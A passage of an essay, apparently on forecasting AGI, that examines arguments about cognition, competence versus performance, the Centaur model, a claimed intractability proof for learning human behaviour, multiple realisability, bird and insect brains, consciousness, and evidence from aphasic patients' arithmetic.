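Block is right about the definition, but the objection shows that performance is still evidence of intelligence. A system of practical size that converses well about almost anything can't be using a table. It has to use the same stored information in many different conversations, which means finding regularities and applying them to new sentences. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion adjustable numbers, or about 10¹² bits at sixteen bits each, which is far too few to store even the five-minute tree.

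The objection is less useful when the test is narrow. A model could memorise the answers for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so 17 × 24 is a poor test of whether it can multiply. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to memorise, so a model that reliably multiplied them correctly would have to be calculating. Many benchmarks fall between these extremes, particularly if a model has seen similar questions in training.

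We can also know that a system generalises without knowing how. Block imagined a computer that calculated the movement of every particle in someone's body, and so reproduced that person's conversation without any table. He doubted that this would be thinking either, but acknowledged that he had only sketched his argument.

### What counts as cognition

Researchers do not agree on what kind of process counts as cognition. In *What is cognition?* (2019), Bayne, Brainard and nine colleagues each gave their own view of what the word means.

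On a broad view, cognition includes any processing of information that guides behaviour. *Reframing cognition*, the introduction to a journal issue on "basal cognition", extends the study of cognition to organisms without neurons, and the issue covers even single cells. A much stricter view requires a creature to have concepts that it can recombine freely and use without a prompt from its surroundings. An animal that can represent a lion as wanting to eat it, but can't represent itself as wanting to eat the lion, would not have concepts in this sense.

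Other proposals lie in between. In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner works backwards from the tests comparative psychologists give to animals, and identifies cognition by a cluster of properties that tend to occur together in the behaviour it controls. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) suggest a "minimal cognitive core" that requires a system to combine what it perceives, draw inferences that respond to feedback and context, and choose actions that affect what it perceives next.

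Four hard cases show how much the choice matters. A thermostat compares one temperature with another and flips a switch. The slime mould *Physarum* is a single large cell with no neurons, but it can find a short route through a maze between two pieces of food. A chess engine examines millions of positions before it moves, but it can only play chess. A language model can discuss the other three cases. The verdicts in the table are rough, and supporters of each view might dispute some of them.

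| Case | Information guides behaviour | Minimal cognitive core | Freely usable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, barely | No, it draws no inferences | No |
| Slime mould | Yes | Arguably | No sign of them |
| Chess engine | Yes | Partly, but its only surroundings are a board | No, or only about chess |
| Language model | Yes | Not by itself; arguably when it operates tools | Disputed |

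None of these views ranks the cases by performance. The chess engine plays chess better than any person, but the slime mould more plausibly has the minimal core of cognition.

Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, describes decades of controversy over such cases, including whether plants and microbes have cognitive processes. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that cognitive science currently can't give conditions that all cases of cognition, and only those, meet. Allen, in *On (not) defining cognition*, thinks this isn't a problem, since biologists manage without a definition of life. Allen seems right, at least for forecasting, where the broad view of cognition is enough. Calling a chess engine cognitive doesn't change how it plays, and a forecaster learns more from knowing which processes let a skill transfer to new tasks.

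### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system's knowledge enables it to do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. For example, Noam Chomsky held that people have the competence to understand sentences of any length, although boredom and limited memory stop them in practice. Similarly, most adults could explain how to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but very few could do it in their heads.

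In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compared people with machines had neglected this distinction. One of his examples was a set of patterns that look meaningless to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. Part of this apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the conditions of the test, because the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that the picture shows nothing. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou also gave people labels and asked which one a machine would choose, people did much better than chance.

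The distinction can excuse a machine's failures in this way, but it can also cast doubt on its successes, such as a perfect score for repeating words that are still in its context. Similarly, a student may do well on an exam by memorizing last year's answers without understanding the subject, or do badly because of a headache despite understanding it.

People can easily blame the conditions for any failure they want to excuse. To check that explanation, researchers can change one condition and test again. The switch of harness on ARC-AGI-3 was roughly such a test, and GPT-6 Astra's much higher score suggests that much of the shortfall had come from the conditions rather than from anything Astra had failed to learn in training. This matters for forecasts because developers can often remove a limit caused by the conditions in weeks, while a missing competence may require new training methods.

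An examiner cannot determine competence from a score alone, though. Block considered the suggestion that people, unlike his table, could keep up a sensible conversation of any length if nothing interfered. He agreed, but pointed out that deciding what counts as interference requires a theory of the internal mechanisms. Anyone who credits a system with more or less ability than it shows is making a claim about its cognition.

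### Centaur

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is an attempt to model human cognition using data on human behaviour. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, kept its parameters fixed, and trained a small set of additional ones on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by human participants. Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than existing cognitive models did, and its predictions also held up under some changes to the experiments. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

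One of their main examples was the two-step task. A player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may give the player treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly over the game.

Suppose the first ship makes one of its rare trips to the red planet, and the alien there gives a reward. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the first ship again. A player who uses a mental model of the game will switch to the second ship, which usually goes to the red planet. People mix the two strategies, and some rely mostly on one of them. When Centaur played the game, it showed the same range of strategies.

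Binz and colleagues then replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Da Pelo and colleagues quote the errors from that test alongside those of newer language models they tested. The error is the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gave a higher probability to what people chose. Raising e to the power of minus the error gives the typical probability the model assigned to a person's choice.

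| Predictor | Average error | Typical probability given to the real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with a file about the task | 0.54 | 58% |
| Specialised cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards removed from the file | 0.67 | 51% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |

Da Pelo and colleagues, who include the cognitive scientist Antonio Lieto, accept that Centaur predicts well but argue that its supporters commit an "ascription fallacy" by treating a match in behaviour as a sign that the same process produced it. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match human choices, so a close match is expected, and many different processes could produce it.

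They offer the Llama 4 result as evidence that a good fit is easy to get without Centaur's special training. This evidence is weak because the file they gave the model showed which aliens would give a reward on the current trial, which the human players couldn't know when they chose. Without that information, the model did hardly better than chance. They also warn against a strict comparison with Centaur's figures, because they had to estimate probabilities by prompting the model with the same question 150 times.

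A better argument uses response times. People usually take longer over choices that are more uncertain. Centaur's uncertainty explained much of the variation in people's response times (a conditional R² of 0.87, against 0.77 for specialised cognitive models), and Binz and colleagues took this as a sign that Centaur captured more than people's choices. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is calculated from the predicted choices, so it adds no separate information about Centaur's process. Centaur itself takes no longer over hard choices than easy ones.

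They also try to measure how closely the process resembles a person's. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) places models on a scale from functional models, which copy only what a system does, to structural models, which also copy how it does it. An aeroplane is a functional model of a bird. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, which illustrates why a perfectly structural model is out of reach.

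For the two-step task, Da Pelo and colleagues list four features of the human process: updating values after each reward, combining those values with a map of the game, holding information in memory, and having a limited memory. They credit Centaur only with holding information, which gives it a structural score of 0.17 out of 1. It scores 0.96 for matching human behaviour and 0.42 overall.

These figures depend on the choice of features and weights, although Da Pelo and colleagues found that moderate changes to the weights kept the overall score between 0.32 and 0.51. More seriously, they judged two of the features from Centaur's general design. Centaur's stored numbers don't change during a game, but its temporary internal activity could keep a running estimate of each alien's value. They say it has no explicit map of the game, but they did not search its activity for one. A better test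 would alter a suspected estimate inside the model and check whether its choices changed as expected, much as Hong and colleagues altered partial products. Da Pelo and colleagues have shown that Centaur's fit doesn't establish a human process, though Centaur may still use one.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Centaur learned a narrow range of human choices. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning human behaviour in general is intractable, meaning that the computation needed would grow too fast to be feasible as situations became more complicated.

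They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with every advantage. She can sample freely from D, a distribution of situations paired with the behaviours people might show in them. Her data contain no errors. She can use any machine-learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, at no cost. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that cognition is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that meets this standard with a reasonable probability:

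Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in it, and B is the set of all behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the length n of the situation's description increases, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. If people might show 4 behaviours out of 100, random choice succeeds 4% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 4.0001% of the time. The limit on the program's length also matters, because without that limit Dr Ingenia could try to write out a table like Block's.

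The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to this problem would also solve another problem that computer scientists believe to be hard. Guerzhoy (2024) describes that other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. We are given example inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program can predict the 0 or 1 perfectly from the input, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which is true.

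Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. She could treat the inputs as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours, run her method, and test the resulting program on new examples. If it beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, none would. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But that problem is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, so they should conclude that her method can't exist.

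Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems decoys at best and reject the claim that AGI will inevitably arrive soon.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The reduction requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance provides, but her original task was to learn from human behaviour. As Guerzhoy points out, D stands for human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

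He shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also imply that learning to separate bright images from dark ones is intractable, although that task is trivial.

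Van Rooij and colleagues state in their appendix that the method has to work regardless of the distribution. With this requirement the proof is valid, but it proves a different claim, that no fast method can learn every function that a computer can calculate quickly, which computer scientists already believed. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn to predict the output from examples. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is this hard to learn.

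One way to repair the proof might be to use hash functions, which people can work through with pencil and paper, so some human behaviour may be unlearnable if the data include only the final answers. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough, because data that included the written steps might make the task much easier, and people mostly carry out procedures for which code already exists. A repaired proof would also have to define human behaviour mathematically and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional networks did well on ImageNet because their design suits natural images, and a design that suits human behaviour might exist too. Guerzhoy argues only that the theorem doesn't rule one out.

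His objection seems decisive against the proof as published. Centaur supports it on a small scale, since it predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than chance. It isn't a strict counterexample to the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get longer, and Psych-101 covers very few of the situations people face. But some human behaviour is evidently regular enough to learn.

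### Human-like behaviour and human-level performance

Even a sound version of the theorem might have little to do with AGI as most forecasters define it. Van Rooij and colleagues use "human-like" and "human-level" almost interchangeably, but they judge success by agreement with what people might do. A chess engine that plays moves no person would consider could fail this standard while beating every human player. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, so a theorem about learning from human behaviour wouldn't apply to it.

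Van Rooij and colleagues aim to show that machines won't have minds like ours, but their theorem is entirely about performance, not cognition in the sense of an underlying process. Dr Ingenia's program would succeed if its outputs matched human behaviour often enough, however it produced them.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use a different argument to conclude that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that no model can capture the behaviour of systems as complex as human beings. They too would need to show that a machine has to model a person to do a person's work.

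That premise is relevant to some jobs. A teacher has to anticipate how pupils will misunderstand a lesson, and a negotiator has to guess what the other side will accept. If human behaviour were unlearnable, machines would be bad at this work, and a definition of AGI that included such jobs would be harder to meet. But people do these jobs with very imperfect predictions, so a machine wouldn't need to predict people perfectly to match human performance.

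## Brain function as one way to produce cognition

Human brains produce cognition, but nobody knows how much of their biology is necessary for it. A machine's lack of neurons matters little to a forecaster if other physical systems could do the same processing, but it matters a lot if the processing depends on fine biological detail. Philosophers have debated this question since the 1960s under the name "multiple realisability".

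### Octopuses and money

Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in a 1967 paper, reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He was arguing against the view that every mental state is a physical and chemical state of the brain. If pain were one particular brain state, that state would have to occur in every creature that feels pain, including reptiles and octopuses, and in no creature that doesn't. Since the view covers all mental states, a single exception would refute it. If mammals and octopuses both get hungry, for example, but hunger has a different chemical basis in each, then hunger isn't a brain state. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that we can find a case like this.

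Putnam allowed that evolution might arrive at the same physical basis for pain every time, though he called this an ambitious hypothesis. The eyes of octopuses and mammals, for example, evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, but have almost identical structures.

His own proposal was that mental states are functional states, which means that what makes something hunger or pain is how it relates to inputs, outputs and other states. He described these relations with a table that lists, for each state and each input, how likely each next state and each output is. A very crude table for thirst might have two states. In the thirsty state, the presence of water usually leads to drinking and then to the other state, where the presence of water usually leads to nothing. Any physical system that follows the table has the states, whether it consists of neurons or transistors. (A table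 this crude would make a toilet cistern thirsty, so a serious one would have to be enormously more detailed.)

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges, which people can make with wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be little more than a long list. Fodor expected psychology to relate to neurology in the same way. He also thought it increasingly likely that automata could fit psychological descriptions without fitting any neurological ones.

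Both men presented this as an empirical bet, and neither had such an automaton to show. Even if they were right, it would mean only that a machine with a mind is possible, not that anyone knows how to build one.

### When are two brains different?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* summarises William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's (1999) argument that Putnam's supporters compare minds loosely and brains strictly. The supporters say a person and an octopus share one mental state, hunger, because both look for food and stop after eating, but they count the two brains as different because the cells and circuits don't match in detail. A looser description might show that the brains match too, and a more detailed description of hunger would show differences between the person's and the octopus's.

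Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying other species, which would hardly work if each species saw in its own way. Their point about loose and strict descriptions is fair, but the success of research on monkeys is mostly evidence about close relatives with similar brains, so it doesn't help much in judging a computer.

Lawrence Shapiro raised a different problem. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two ways of realising a corkscrew, he argued, because the metal makes no difference to how either one pulls a cork. If two devices really do the job in different ways, they have so little in common that the only laws covering both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. This may be a good reason for scientists not to treat them as one kind of thing. But someone who has mice mostly wants to know whether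 a mousetrap will catch them. Similarly, forecasts of AGI concern whether a machine will be able to do certain work, and it may not matter whether the machine belongs to the same scientific kind as a person.

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), turned these ideas into a test. Two systems are multiple realisers of something if one science classes them together, another classes them apart, the features that differ help each do the job, and the differences go beyond ordinary variation between individuals. Corkscrews with different coloured handles fail the test because colour does nothing to pull a cork, and those with slightly different handle lengths fail because that is only individual variation.

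Many of the standard examples from psychology fail too. Often the two creatures turn out not to be in the same psychological state, or their brains differ no more than brains do from one individual to another. But Polger and Shapiro do accept the compound eyes of insects and the camera eyes of mammals as a real case of multiple realization, according to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS) review *The Multiple Realization Book*.

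How rare the real cases are depends partly on how strict the test is. In the discussion under Polger and Shapiro's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that living things constantly have to keep a function steady while their parts change. For instance, the reflex that stabilises our vision when we move our heads has to keep working as a child's head grows. Polger and Shapiro replied that this kind of variation doesn't count, because nobody has thought it would stop scientists from explaining the mind in terms of the brain. They also concluded that artificial intelligence didn't supply the missing evidence. They wrote this before large language models, but more capable machines wouldn't necessarily change that conclusion, because performing as well as a person doesn't establish that a machine is in the same psychological state.

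Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that anything that did everything a neuron does would have to be physically a lot like a neuron. This is an objection to a thought experiment in which philosophers often imagine replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, until the whole brain is silicon and the person carries on talking as before. Cao points out that spikes are only part of a neuron's inputs and outputs. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the tissue, and to ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. They change their own future responses, they have to act at the right speed, and neighbouring cells called astrocytes help regulate their synapses.

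A computer might simulate the neuron instead, but Cao notes that simulating even one protein interaction for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. A process can be computable in theory but impossible to compute in the time and space available.

Cao's doubts apply to all the states and processes of a typical brain taken together. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about specific abilities under restricted conditions, and cites some artificial neural networks as relatively successful alternative realisations. It is unclear how far the doubts apply to AGI, which would need very broad abilities but wouldn't have to reproduce a person's whole mental life.

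### Birds without a layered cortex

Neuroscientists consider the neocortex, a six-layered outer sheet of brain tissue found in mammals, particularly important for cognition. Crows and their relatives provide a test of this claim, because birds have nothing that looks like a neocortex. The corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of large clusters of cells without visible layers, and researchers long thought birds were cognitively limited.

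*Why birds are smart* (Onur Güntürkün and colleagues, 2024) reports that several groups of birds do well across a range of cognitive tasks, despite having very small brains compared with large mammals. An earlier review from Güntürkün's group, *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (2021), describes the cognitive abilities of crows and parrots as on a par with those of apes. Simone Pika and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens a version of a test battery for primates. By the age of four months, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of it, with spatial tasks the main exception. Eight birds are a small sample, and the battery covers only some of what apes can do, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that advanced cognition needs a six-layered cortex.

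One region of the bird brain functions much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, but the two regions do not descend from a single structure in a common ancestor. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a series of studies in *Science* that provide the best evidence yet that birds and mammals independently evolved the neural pathways behind their intelligence. The studies also found surprisingly similar circuits in the two groups.

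That similarity makes birds a weaker case for multiple realisability than they first appear. By the criteria Polger and Shapiro (2017) apply in *Bird Brains*, the layers might be irrelevant to cognition, just as the colour of a corkscrew's handle is irrelevant to pulling a cork. If the circuits produce cognition, and birds just arrange them differently in space, then the physical process of thinking may be much the same in birds and mammals.

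There are two plausible reasons for the similarity. Perhaps there are few good ways to build a clever brain, and the same one evolved twice, as in Putnam's example of eyes. In that case machines might need something like it too. Or perhaps birds and mammals started from the same materials. Both inherited neurons, synapses and the same basic region of the forebrain from an ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago, and evolution could only modify what was already there. Engineers don't have that restriction. Studying more birds won't settle which explanation is right, because all birds think with neurons.

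### The argument from physical difference

People who doubt that AI can match human abilities often point to other features of the brain. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. The human brain is the only known system with general intelligence.
2. It has neurons that fire spikes, many types of cell, and chemical signals that act on whole groups of cells.
3. AI systems have none of these.
4. So AI systems cannot be generally intelligent.

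This version of the argument from mechanism assumes, without saying so, that general intelligence requires at least one of the listed features. The brain is also wet and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but nobody counts the lack of those properties against AI systems. A layered cortex would have seemed a good candidate for the list before researchers properly tested crows, which lack one but can solve complex problems.

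The third premise is roughly true of today's leading systems, although their design owes something to neuroscience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists several borrowed principles. The most basic is that a network stores information in the weights of its connections. Another is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, much as real synapses sometimes fail to transmit. But many of the developments behind AI's recent success have moved away from the brain. A decade ago, researchers had high hopes for recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves as brain circuits do. Most language models now use transformers instead. This history suggests that being less like a brain is not a serious handicap.

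Experts who stress the differences don't necessarily accept the argument's conclusion. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's on-off model of neurons is "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired like that. He is criticising the model as biology, and it can still be useful in engineering even if it describes neurons badly. The same article presents the brain's variety of cells and connections as a possible guide to improving AI. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* also emphasises fundamental differences, but warns against explaining competence purely by size, since bees perform complex tasks with tiny brains.

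Evidence for the missing premise would have to show what happens without the feature. Comparing animals provides some evidence of this kind, but it reveals little about spikes, because both clever and simple animals use them. Experiments on machines would be more direct. If AI systems kept failing at a task however much their developers trained them, then succeeded once the developers added a counterpart of slow chemical signalling, that would be a good reason to think that the signalling, or something equivalent, matters for the task. A mathematical proof that no system without the feature could do the task with realistic time and memory would be stronger still, but nobody has produced one for general intelligence.

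Even that wouldn't be quite enough, because a computer might simulate the feature. Programmers can already simulate spikes fairly easily. The argument is therefore most plausible if it claims that some biological detail matters for general intelligence and that imitating it on a computer takes too much computation. Cao's remarks about protein simulation give this version some support, but somebody would still have to show that cognition depends on detail that fine.

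### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Neuroscientists usually find out which parts of a brain matter by damaging them or recording their activity. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried such methods on a simulation of the 6502 chip. The simulation included all 3,510 transistors and was accurate enough to run old video games, and they observed it while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In the table, a register is a small store for data inside the chip, and the accumulator is the register that holds the results of arithmetic.

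| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing transistors one at a time | Some that only one game needed | They do simple jobs such as adding, and none is specific to a game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strongly "tuned" transistors | The five examples have no direct role in setting the brightness |
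| Correlating transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall | The simple interactions that produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms much like those in real brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region from another's past activity | Correctly, that registers affect the accumulator | That the accumulator also affects the registers |
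| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

The methods found some real features of the chip, including its clock. But someone who had only these results could easily conclude, wrongly, that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor and a set of brightness detectors.

The removal experiment is the most relevant to the argument from physical difference. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, so each of them is necessary for playing the games on that chip. But Jonas and Kording's chip was itself a program, running on a computer with quite different hardware. Damaging a system can show which parts that particular design depends on, but not whether another design could do without them. Evidence that people lose an ability when they lose a type of cell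 therefore can't by itself establish that a machine needs a counterpart of that cell.

Researchers can also wrongly dismiss a part as unimportant. Removing any one of another 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, but some of them may matter for other programs, or later in the same games. Similarly, a neural detail that makes no difference in a simple laboratory task may still matter in ordinary life, so a null result doesn't prove that machines can manage without it.

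Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain, which is slower, noisier and far more parallel. They also acknowledge that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating one operation instead of starting a game. Still, the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of component and behaves identically every time.

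### Simulating whole nervous systems

Reproducing a system doesn't require understanding it. Jonas and Kording's simulation worked because engineers had mapped every connection in the chip and knew what a transistor does. Biologists increasingly have such maps for small nervous systems but know much less about what each neuron does with its inputs.

Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Signals often did not spread as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. This is direct evidence that a faithful simulation of the worm, at least, would need to include chemical signalling outside the synapses.

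Simulations have improved despite this. Mengdi Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined detailed models of worm neurons with a simulated body and surroundings. Their virtual worm zigzagged towards a target much as real worms approach food. The simulation reproduces one behaviour of real worms, which also learn, mate, lay eggs and avoid danger.

Fruit flies have given more encouraging results. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues then built a model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they reach a threshold. The model still correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and starting to feed. Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and set the unknown properties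 of its neurons by training it to detect motion. The network predicted the responses of many types of real neuron. Wiring and a task seem to explain a good deal about these short reactions to what a fly senses, even without the finer chemistry. Hunger, sleep and mood may be harder to explain this way because they depend more on slow chemical signals.

Larger maps followed in 2025. In April, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, along with recordings from many of the same neurons. In October, another group released a map of the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Mapping a complete mouse brain is a much bigger task, and mapping a human brain is bigger still.

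The leading AI systems didn't come from work on simulating brains. The models that now find security flaws in browsers, for example, don't use any animal's wiring diagram. Slow progress on simulating worms is therefore a much weaker reason to expect slow progress on AGI than to expect slow progress on copying brains.

### Consciousness and capability

Some of the best-known recent arguments about brains and machines concern consciousness, which means having experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red. They are easy to mistake for arguments about what machines will be able to do.

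In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that consciousness depends on being alive. In a computer, we can separate the program from the machine that runs it. Seth doubts that we can do this for a brain, because what its cells do is closely tied to what they are made of and to keeping themselves alive. He connects experience with the brain's regulation of the body, down to the level of metabolism. He also argues that simulating a process doesn't necessarily create it. For example, a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like.

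Critics question whether life is the right dividing line. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Experience may have more than one physical basis even among animals. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) defend a limited form of multiple realisability for it in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*.

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) thinks views like Seth's don't correct the basic mistake. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but writes that his findings don't reflect its views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His argument has four steps.

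1. Physical processes are continuous. A voltage in a chip is not in itself a 0 or a 1.
2. It becomes a symbol only when someone divides the possible voltages into a finite set of meaningful states.
3. Only an agent that already has experiences can do this.
4. So computation depends on experience and cannot be what produces it.

Lerchner doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious, but he thinks that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution rather than its program.

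The second step is disputable, because a chip's voltages can steer a robot round an obstacle whether or not anybody thinks of them as symbols. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. The two sides disagree about whether experience is like the hurricane or the arithmetic. Even if both men are right about experience, much of the work that AGI forecasts concern, such as writing software or proving theorems, is clearly like the arithmetic. A proof can be correct whether or not the system that found it felt anything. Seth himself writes that "Intelligence and consciousness are not the same thing".

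His and Lerchner's conclusions would therefore change performance forecasts only if some performance requires experience, and the best evidence that it does comes from people. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight, but they rarely act on this information unless asked to guess. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) found that learning can also depend on awareness. They played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. When the tone lasted until the puff, people learned to blink in time whether or not they noticed the connection, but when there was a gap, only those who noticed it learned. In both cases, flexible use of information seems to go with awareness of it. It would also be odd for evolution to have produced something as elaborate as experience if it did nothing useful. If computers can't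 have experiences, they might fall short wherever people rely on awareness, perhaps in coping with unfamiliar situations.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. When people become aware of something, their brains also make the information available to many processes at once, including memory, speech and planning. Supporters of global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, think consciousness consists of this sharing. If they are wrong, the sharing could still make behaviour flexible, and engineers can build it into a machine without deciding whether the machine feels anything. In people, learning to link a tone to a puff of air that comes after a gap goes with awareness, but a short program can learn the same link across a gap of any length, so the ability need not require awareness in a machine.

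The hypothesis also fits poorly with the arguments that would have to support it. Lerchner accepts that AI can simulate consciousness. If experience affects what people do, a good enough simulation should reproduce those effects in behaviour, unless the physical processes behind them are impossible to compute or would take far too much computation to simulate. If today's AI systems have no experiences, as Seth thinks likely, then nothing they can already do requires experience.

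## Language and thought in the brain and in language models

Neuroscientists have found that people use different parts of the brain for language and for reasoning. Some critics of AGI forecasts conclude from this that a language model can master language without being able to think. The finding is well supported in adults, but the conclusion depends on further assumptions. The most doubtful is that a system trained on text learns only what the human language areas do.

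### Calculation without grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. A stroke or an infection had destroyed large parts of each man's left hemisphere. None could put together a new sentence or use grammar to understand one. When they heard or read "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man, they did no better than chance.

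Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same symbols but have different answers. The men did their calculations in ordinary digits, with pencil and paper but no calculator.

| Test (maximum score) | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
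| Addition (20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Reversible subtractions (40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions (40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Calculations with brackets (64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The bracket problems are the closest parallel to grammar, because the solver has to treat part of a string as a unit. For example, 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The men made many mistakes on these problems, but only 7 of their 192 answers showed the left-to-right error. They also did well on the 13, 15 and 18 times tables, which they had never learned by heart, so they weren't just remembering answers from school. Two of them had trouble with number words but none with digits, so they probably weren't calculating by silently talking to themselves.

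The men could still match most single words to pictures, so the study is mainly evidence about grammar. They had also learned arithmetic before their injuries, and Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn it.

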